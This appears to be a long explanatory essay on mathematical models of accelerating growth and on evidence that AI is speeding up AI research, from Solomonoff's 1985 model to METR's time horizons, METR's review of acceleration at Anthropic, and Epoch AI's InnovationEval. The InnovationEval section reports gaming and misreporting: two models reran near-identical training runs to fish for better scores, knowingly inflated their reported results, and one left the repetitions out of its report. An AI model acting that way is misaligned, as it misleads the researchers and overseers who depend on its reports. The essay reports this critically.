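Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec discussed these equations together in 2003. Kurzweil favoured X·log X, partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He also argued that the total value of a network with n users is proportional to n·log n. If the Internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. In a passage Sandberg quotes, he said he found it difficult to justify a power greater than 1 on theoretical grounds.

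The equation describes the speed of discovery, and Kurzweil does not show that this follows the same rule as the value of a network to its users, even if the network argument is right about that value. Ord offers a more relevant version, in which X is the number of AI researchers. If each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to log X because they learn from one another, progress is proportional to X·log X. He adds that duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily outweigh this small gain.

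Moravec's squared rule has a clearer mechanism, since people buy more computers when they are cheaper. But it requires that knowledge increase the number of computers without limit, and it doesn't account for the possibility that research may get harder.

Vinge's 1993 essay, reproduced in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, contains no equation. He describes "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and argues that machines smarter than people would create still smarter machines on ever shorter timescales. Sandberg points out that this could mean either kind of growth, depending on how fast the doubling time falls.

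The two would be hard to distinguish with data. Over a limited range, X(1 + ln X) looks like a power of X, with an exponent of 1.13 when X has grown a thousandfold and 1.07 when it has grown a millionfold. Someone who measured an exponent of 1.1 could conclude that a singularity was coming even if the true curve had none.

### Solomonoff's model of 1985

The oldest of these models also has the most concrete numbers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. Let L be the size of the research community, counting both humans and machines, with L = 1 at the start. Each year people spend a fixed sum on machines that do research, so

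dL/dt = RV

V also starts at 1. R measures spending: when R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. Computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers:

d(ln V)/dt = aL

Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubles the computing power per dollar every four years, which makes a equal to ln 2 divided by 4, or 0.1733. Dividing one rate by the other gives dL/dV = R/(aL), so (L² − 1)/2 = R(V − 1)/a. Substituting for V leaves an equation in L alone:

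dL/dt = a(L² − 1)/2 + R

The L² term makes growth hyperbolic for any positive R. Solomonoff published singularity dates for three levels of spending, and Sandberg repeats them, but solving the printed equation gives slightly earlier dates.

| R | Printed date | Recomputed date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

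The errors are too small to affect the argument. A hundredfold cut in spending delays the singularity by only 17 years, because falling prices soon make up for the smaller budget.

In the middle case, the research community reaches twice its original size after 5.3 years, ten times after 9.8 and a hundred times after 10.9, with nearly all the growth coming in the last few months.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R 0.1 and put the infinity around 2036. He added in an afterthought that the hardware might cost 3 to 10 times more than he had assumed, but that fewer machines might be enough, because the parts of one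 large machine can share ideas better than separate people can.

He did not take the infinity literally. He expected a research community at least 100 times larger, and wrote that infinities in science usually show where equations stop being valid. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, since past price drops had required new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. The model also assumes that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast. If each halving of the price takes more research than the last, the explosion comes later or not at all.

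### Cities that must keep innovating

The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West tried to measure the strength of a feedback, which Solomonoff had assumed for his. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo et al., 2007) compared cities of different sizes. According to the summary in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, wages, patents, disease and crime rise faster than population, while petrol stations, electrical cables and road surface rise more slowly. A city twice as large therefore produces more than twice as much but needs less than twice the infrastructure.

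They turned this into a growth equation. A city uses its output to maintain what it has and to expand. If P is its population,

dP/dt = hP^φ − mP

where h depends on how much the city produces and how much each addition costs, m covers upkeep, and φ is the measured exponent. With φ below 1, the city stops growing at a certain size, as an animal does. With φ above 1, a city that can pay for its upkeep grows to infinity in finite time.

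Bettencourt and colleagues did not expect any city to reach that point. Resources run short first, and growth turns into collapse unless an innovation loosens the limit and starts a new cycle. As a city grows, the time between necessary innovations shrinks in proportion to 1/P^(φ − 1), with P measured at the start of each cycle. Innovation only postpones the crisis, because these intervals shrink to zero at a finite date.

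But the exponents are small, so the intervals shrink slowly. *Scaling trajectories of cities* found that when a Swedish city doubled in size over time, average wages rose by 9.4 per cent, which corresponds to a φ of 1.13. For the intervals to halve, a city would have to become about 210 times larger, which no existing city of a million people could do.

The Swedish data also cast doubt on the method. Comparing cities at one date gives a wage gain of only 3.9 per cent per doubling, or a φ of 1.06. Bettencourt and colleagues measured differences between cities, but a growth equation describes how one city changes over time. If growth net of upkeep starts at 2 per cent a year in both cases, the singularity is roughly 390 years away with an exponent of 1.13 and about 900 years away with an exponent of 1.06.

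### Is infinite knowledge an objection?

In *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, Hakenes and Irmen (2005) follow the economist Robert Solow in ruling out infinite knowledge. Because knowledge is used in production, infinite knowledge would mean infinite income per person. Exponential growth passes their two tests, one for the future and one for the past, only if the number of researchers stays constant.

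Once the population grows, exponential growth fails the test for the past, which requires knowledge to approach zero infinitely far back in time. The number of researchers shrinks towards zero going back in time, and progress slows with it, so knowledge levels off above zero and some of it must always have existed. Kurzweil's double exponential has the same form, with resources in place of researchers. In the example above, where W is 1 at the start, running the curve backwards never brings W below 0.49, so about half of the initial knowledge would have existed before anyone devoted resources to computing.

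Hakenes and Irmen found that their more general equations pass both tests only for one exact combination of starting values. They concluded that finding the right equation might not be easy. But tests that reject nearly every growth equation give little reason to reject the hyperbolic ones in particular. Solomonoff and Sandberg drew a more natural conclusion, that simple equations hold for a limited period. Ord adds that a hyperbola might be accurate for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capabilities.

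Some metrics can even become infinite without implying anything absurd, such as infinite knowledge. If an AI system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite, this means only that its accuracy has reached 100 per cent on the tasks being measured, and it may still be unable to do others.

*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten of Princeton CITP, argues that there is no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity and that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that population and output had done so over the long run. Felten is right that faster-than-exponential growth need not end in a singularity, as the logarithmic case shows, but any feedback with φ above 1 provides a theoretical basis for one. It is hard to show whether such a feedback operates in the real world,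 and for how long.

One of the *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* says that a "simple resistive term" can remove any singularity, but whether it does depends on how fast the resistance grows. In the city equation, upkeep is a resistive term, and growth still becomes infinite. In contrast, dX/dt = X² − X³/K levels off at K, because the cubic term grows faster than the squared term and equals it when X = K. A model with a ceiling needs resistance that grows faster than the feedback, and the modeler has to explain where that resistance comes from.

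### Feedback takes time

Ord also has an objection that does not depend on ceilings. All the equations so far assume that each improvement immediately speeds up the next, but someone has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build its successor. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

The standard hyperbolic example, dX/dt = 0.02X², reaches infinity in year 50. Suppose instead that each year's gains take effect only at the end of the year:

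next year's X = X + 0.02X²

X is then 18 in year 50, about 575 in year 55 and about 10^36 in year 60. It is still finite, because it has grown by a finite amount in each of a finite number of steps.

Ord proves that a singularity in such a model requires generation times to shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and gains to add up to an unlimited total. Beyond that, the size of each gain hardly matters. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, even if every generation multiplies X by 2^X. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, an nth gain of only 1/n is enough.

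He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some improvements, such as new instructions around an unchanged model, take seconds, but they soon run out. Better training takes months, and new chip-making machinery can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth will speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

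This is a strong argument against a literal infinity, but it is only weak evidence against danger or upheaval because, as Ord says, even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Whether growth accelerates depends on the exponent, and researchers have recently tried to estimate it for AI. They focus on software because, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains, improved software can contribute to further research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

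Their usual starting point is a growth equation from Charles Jones:

dX/dt = gL^λ X^(1 − β)

X is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant human staff, the growth rate of X falls over time.

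Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so L is proportional to X, and

dX/dt = gX^(1 + λ − β)

The φ of the basic growth equation is therefore 1 + λ − β, with g now also covering the number of chips. It is above 1 when λ is greater than β, or in other words when

r = λ/β > 1

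This ratio, r, is the return to research effort: the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of effort then more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if r is below 1.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Data on training and on the computing needed to run a model at a given level of performance suggest that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. Research effort, measured by staff at leading AI companies, grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these rates, 0.92 and 0.86, gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

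| Estimate | Based on | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

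Only Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had already judged the evidence inconclusive but considered hyperbolic growth in software plausible enough to prepare for.

The predicted date depends heavily on r. Suppose AI took over all the research today, with no duplicated effort (λ = 1) and efficiency initially rising at its present pace. An r of 1.07 would give a φ of 1.065 and a singularity in about 17 years. The top of Tadepalli's range, 2.52, would give one in less than two years, and the bottom would give none. More duplication would lengthen both times, so r alone doesn't determine the date.

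The denominator is uncertain too. Tadepalli's range for the growth of research staff gives values of r from 0.80 to 1.44, even if the efficiency figure is exactly right. Counting staff also leaves out the computing that researchers use for experiments. If that computing grew faster than the staff, total research effort did too, and r would be lower.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

Tadepalli criticises the simple equation for treating enough mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant one. His own model separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Improving efficiency alone eventually leaves research waiting for humans to do the remaining tasks, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above 1 on both.

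He estimated the return for capability by combining the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete with the distribution of task lengths. The result was 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of cases. He warns against reading this as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of cases. Better data on efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens, more than everything else in the model combined.

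His model leaves out the computing used for training and experiments, which could be decisive according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If extra researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing, the test is still whether λ exceeds β. If they can't, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can achieve only a limited amount with a fixed stock of chips. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find, in which case a constant human staff could cause one too. Their baseline estimate suggests that researchers can easily substitute for computing, but the result is very sensitive to how they measure it.

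AI might also use scarce computing better by choosing more informative experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) measured this skill, known as research taste, and entered the result into a forecasting model with parameters chosen by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The share of simulations in which better taste alone made progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 per cent. A second model that *TasteVal* examined, which leaves taste out, requires AI's effect on research to exceed 0.154 for each point on an index of general capability. Its builders estimated the effect at about 0.09, based on reported speed-ups.

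Even a reliable estimate above 1 would cover only the recent past. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that the returns may fall as human labour, experiments or training become bottlenecks, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that nobody knows when such frictions will set in. Under Ord's general test, whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole curve from the starting point onwards, so no measurement over a limited stretch can settle the question.

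## Measures taken from AI systems and AI research

Population, world output and computing prices are indirect evidence of what technology can do. Even the recent estimates of r, the return to AI research, use the size of companies' research staff, partly because outsiders can see little else. Other researchers have tried to measure AI systems directly, by how much of a professional's time they save, how long a task they can finish, and how much of the work of building their successors they already do.

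The last of these comes closest to measuring the feedback behind an intelligence explosion, which historical growth data probably can't show in advance. But the new series cover only a few years, and the data often come from the company whose progress they measure.

### Seconds per translated word

In 2022, the translation company Translated announced that it had measured the speed of progress towards the singularity. Professional translators often start with a machine's draft and correct it. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines Time to Edit as the time a translator spends checking and correcting a text, divided by its number of words. The company collected more than 2 billion edits that 136,000 freelancers made in its editing program, Matecat.

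Average Time to Edit fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023, according to The Next Web (2023). The decline was nearly linear, at roughly 0.2 seconds a year. At that rate, the average would reach one second around the start of 2028. A top professional needs about one second a word to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes. Translated called this point the singularity, which its announcement, carried by MultiLingual's *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022), defines as the moment when AI equals human intelligence.

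Extending the result from translation to general intelligence assumes that good translation requires an accurate model of the world. That may be partly true, but the data cover only translation. They also show no acceleration, since the time saved each year was constant. This is closer to Sandberg's "linear takeover", in which machines overtake people at a steady pace, than to the singularities that other researchers had fitted to growth data.

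The same data can nevertheless produce a finite-time singularity if one plots the number of words a translator checks per second:

words per second = 5/(2033 − t)

This gives 0.5 at the start of 2023, 1 at the start of 2028 and infinity at the start of 2033, when the straight line for Time to Edit reaches zero. The infinity is meaningless because checking a word always takes some time.

Translated suggested that the trend was linear because each further improvement took exponentially more resources, which the industry supplied. For example, computing power doubled every two years, and training algorithms became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2019. Vinge had raised the same possibility for hardware and software.

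The company's choice of data also affects the trend. It dropped every sentence that needed no edits, which removes the best machine translations. As the software improves, more sentences drop out and the harder ones remain, so the average may understate progress. The company also left out sentences that took more than ten seconds a word, and languages with little data, which makes machine translation look better than it is overall. Its error counts are a useful second measure. They show about 50 errors per thousand words in the machine's draft and about 10 after a top translator had reviewed it.

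### A countdown to 2034

In February 2026 Cam Pedersen published a half-serious blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, with a countdown to the millisecond. He called the exercise "unhinged" but explained his method in full, and the post shows how easily a curve-fitting program can produce a singularity date.

Pedersen used five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
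- the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases, inverted so that shorter gaps score higher
- the number of AI papers on "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in models without anyone having designed them, over the previous 12 months
- the share of code written by AI, from figures for the coding assistant Copilot

He fitted a hyperbola to each:

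y = k/(t* − t) + c

Each series had its own k and c, but all five shared the singularity date t*. The t* with the smallest total error was always the latest date his search allowed.

A perfectly straight line shows why. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year, from 0 to 60 over six years, so that it is 30 after three. For any later singularity date, one can choose k and c so that the hyperbola passes through the first and last points exactly. The error in the middle then depends on the date:

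| Singularity, years after the first point | Hyperbola at year 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 | 24.7 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 29.9 | 0.1 |

A hyperbola bends sharply only near its singularity, and a short stretch far from it is almost straight. When a hyperbola is fitted to a series that follows a straight line, moving the singularity date later therefore always improves the fit, and there is no best date. A search returns the latest date it is allowed to try, whether that is 2100 or 3000. The same happens with a series that levels off, as exam scores must when they approach 100 per cent.

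Pedersen then examined each series separately and accepted a date only if R² peaked there and then declined. Only the series of papers on emergence met this test, with a peak on a Tuesday in 2034. Removing any other series left the date unchanged, while removing the papers moved it back to the edge of the search range. After a reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. The Copilot series had only two points, which a curve with two free constants fits perfectly whatever the date.

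Pedersen's test is better than a search over all five series at once, but a peak does not show that a series is hyperbolic. Suppose a series has the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in five successive years, which is exponential growth. His search would still find a peak about a year and a half after the last value, with an R² of 0.999. Adding a sixth value, 32, would move the peak about ten months later. Any series that bends upwards can produce a date this way, so the papers on emergence may just have grown exponentially for a while.

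Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerated. The first conclusion depends on his choice of scale. He fitted the curve to the logarithm of tokens per dollar because the values ranged over five orders of magnitude, and exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The second conclusion is plausible, but he counted papers rather than their share of all AI papers, so the growth of the whole field adds to the curve.

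### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a measure with a clearer meaning, the 50 per cent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length means the time a human expert needs, so it measures the task's difficulty. The model usually finishes much faster.

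METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a model's time horizon is measured. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and uses the average time of their successful attempts as each task's length. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

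Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. On a two-hour task the odds are 1 to 1, or a 50 per cent chance. On a four-hour task they are 1 to 2, or a 33 per cent chance. On a 30-minute task they are 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance, so the model's 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes.

The tasks used to measure a time horizon are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of what happened before, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any two hours of office work. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Even on suitable tasks, a horizon describes an average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed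 at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Exponential or faster

In the original data, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
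|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The new figure for 2019 onwards still uses the old estimates for the earliest models. With either set of tasks, the doubling time is shorter for more recent models, as it would be if growth were hyperbolic. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post based on the earlier figures, argues that horizons now grow tenfold a year, though it also considers a return to the seven-month doubling by the end of 2026.

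METR itself fits an exponential, which matched the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejected a logistic curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. The comparison is good evidence about the years to early 2025, but most of the models behind the faster recent trend came later. The shorter doubling times could also reflect a single change to a steeper exponential around 2024. Nagy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a century of computing data.

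There is a reasonable case that the 50 per cent horizon will grow hyperbolically. Like the average time between mistakes, it can become infinite without infinite ability, since a system would only have to succeed at least half the time at every task length. The horizon might therefore grow faster than exponentially as a model gets better at noticing and correcting its own mistakes.

The rate of progress is harder to measure because METR's estimates depend on its choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, making the trend between them steeper even though the models had not changed. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had human times for only five and estimated the rest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an uncertainty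 range of 170 to 729 minutes.

The models then became too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. At 89 days per doubling, a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 would reach 16 hours in less than five months. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Reliable data therefore ended just when they would have been most useful for distinguishing hyperbolic from exponential growth.

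On 20 November 2026 METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. But models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

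Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on a fourth, WeirdML V2, although it had too little early data on that test to rule one out. A likely cause of the difference is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best when a computer can check the answer, which is easy in programming and mathematics. The acceleration may therefore be real but limited to work that computers can easily check.

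METR collects these data itself, mostly from models that anyone can use, so outsiders can repeat much of the work. If the doubling time kept getting shorter on an unchanged set of tasks, with human times for the long ones, that would be good evidence of growth faster than exponential.

### Acceleration inside Anthropic

A time horizon measures what a model can do, not whether it helps build the next one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues in *When AI builds itself* that public tests can't reveal AI's effect on AI development, and that measuring this effect requires evidence from inside the companies. METR obtained some of that evidence in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people.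 They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the best score rose before and after October 2025:

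| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

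METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and weaken the result. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do, which would not weaken the result.

Progress could speed up without AI assistance if a company simply spent more on computing, and total AI computing capacity has grown very quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, with other causes more important in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times its old level, AI assistance accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have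 raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level.

The public can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters a great deal for the models of self-improving technology, but readers can't check the analysis behind it.

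The result also depends on whether models that Anthropic had not released are included. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. He gives the estimate as about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document and 1.9 when recent internal models are included. People who rely on public data therefore see the trend late and may fit a different trend line.

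Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read the private version of the company's August risk report and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The later estimate had a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say confidently whether the true value was above or below 2.

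### One change of pace

METR's estimate is the best direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it compares only two periods. It fits both a pace that doubled once and then stayed constant and a pace that is about to double again. In the example based on Moravec's equations, machines double the pace of research only two years before the singularity. In Ord's account, research could equally well settle into a faster but steady exponential. Data from after October 2026 would distinguish these two outcomes only if they showed the pace still rising.

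The comparison also assumes that a point on the index means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a thermometer has this property but no measure of AI ability does. If the best models in three successive years score 100, 110 and 130, progress seems to have doubled in speed. Another index could rank the same models in the same order but score them 100, 120 and 130, and progress would seem to have halved in speed.

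Lewis's objection is strongest against precise claims, such as a speed-up of 1.9 rather than 1.5. It is weaker when many different measures change pace at the same time, but most of the measures that have done so concern programming and mathematics.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, alongside measures of oversight and computing use. The estimate doesn't depend on test scores.

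The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured automation in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of work. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated each kind's level of automation from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely on its own). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

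The scale comes from Epoch AI, whose proposed taxonomy of AI research lists more than sixty tasks. Epoch's researchers used their judgement to rate each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic's sample is much larger and comes from real work.

By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above the level of collaboration between people and AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

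The rise is very fast, but some of it may come from dividing the scale into levels. If AI already collaborates on most tasks, a moderate improvement can move many of them up a level within a few months. The share's growth must also slow as it approaches 100 per cent. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, possibly with near-full automation by the end of that year. This could happen, but the last few tasks may take the longest to automate, and six months of data can't show how long that will be.

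The share of the work that Claude leads also does not translate directly into speed. Suppose the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no human time at all, and AI gave no help with the rest. People would then have to do only 74 per cent of their old work, so the whole would be finished 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. A share of 50 per cent would double the speed, and a share of 90 per cent would multiply it by ten. The actual gain could be larger than 1.35, because AI also saves time on tasks that people lead, or smaller, because people must check Claude's work.

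Counts of computer code have the same problem. Readers discussing Thomas Kwa's analysis of code output at Anthropic point out that faster coding lets a team try more ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common. If researchers spend half their time on work that code can't replace, even instant programming will at most double the pace of research.

Anthropic supplies all the data for its index, chooses the categories and uses its own models as judges. The company says it will give independent evaluators access to check the figures. Until then, the index is most useful for comparing months, and only if the tasks and the judging model stay the same. A rising share would show that automation is spreading, but Anthropic would also have to measure how quickly it gets results to show that research is accelerating.

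### Can a model invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's attempt to test whether models can make discoveries, rather than only lead tasks under supervision. Epoch's InnovationEval gives a model a problem that human researchers recently solved in a paper the model has never seen, and measures how much of their improvement the model can achieve.

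Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique better than Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong existing technique in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and interpret the results.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, apparently by copying earlier methods. But Sol's technique made training much slower, and at equal training times it achieved only 15 per cent of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

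Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's report did not mention the repetitions. Human researchers would have to check such work carefully, which would use up some of the time AI saves. This misreporting is also a reason for caution about any index, including Anthropic's, in which AI models assess the work of AI models.

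Tests of newer models partly answered whether ideas or execution held the agents back. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result, so they had trouble with execution even when they did not need to invent anything.

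Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can double the pace of a research team by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions and judge the answers. The explosive models of Solomonoff, Moravec and the recent AI researchers require machines that do all of the researchers' work. Epoch AI's result is evidence that the few AI systems it tested could not yet do this, though it comes from only one problem.

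Epoch AI designed and ran the test, so the result does not depend on figures from the developers. But a single round does not show how fast models are improving. Owen and Bye believe that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have, and they plan to repeat the test. Each repetition will need a new discovery, because later models will have been trained on text about the old one, and some discoveries are harder to match than others. An increase from 15 to 60 per cent could therefore be due to better models or an easier problem, unless each round uses several discoveries and tests older models on them too.

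## Why the measures disagree and how to compare them

Researchers have looked for accelerating change in quantities as different as the number of people alive and the length of programming task that an AI can finish. These are the main attempts:

| Quantity | Period covered | Best-fitting shape | Predicted date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population (von Foerster and colleagues) | AD 1–1958 | Hyperbolic | 2026 | Growth rate peaked around 1970 |
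| World population (Johansen and Sornette) | AD 0 to the 1990s | Hyperbolic with waves | 2052 | Date moved later as new data arrived |
| World output (Roodman) | 10,000 BC–2019 | Hyperbolic with random shocks | 2047 | Growth about 3% a year, below the 1960s |
| World output (Hanson) | 2 million BC to the late 20th century | Three exponential steps | Next step between 1976 and 2075 | No new step yet |
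| Milestones (Modis) | Big Bang to 1995 | Logistic | Peak around 1990 | Next milestone ten years early, by his count |
| Milestones (Korotayev) | First galaxies to 1995 | Hyperbolic | 2029 | No agreed rule for counting new milestones |
| Energy rate density (Chaisson) | Last 12 billion years | General rise | None | World average flat from 1970 to about 2010 |
| Computing per dollar (Nagy and colleagues) | 19th century to the 2000s | Faster than exponential, or two exponentials | Too uncertain to give | Doubling time steady at about 1.7 years |
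| Time to edit a translation (Translated) | 2015–2023 | Linear | 2028 | Not yet due |
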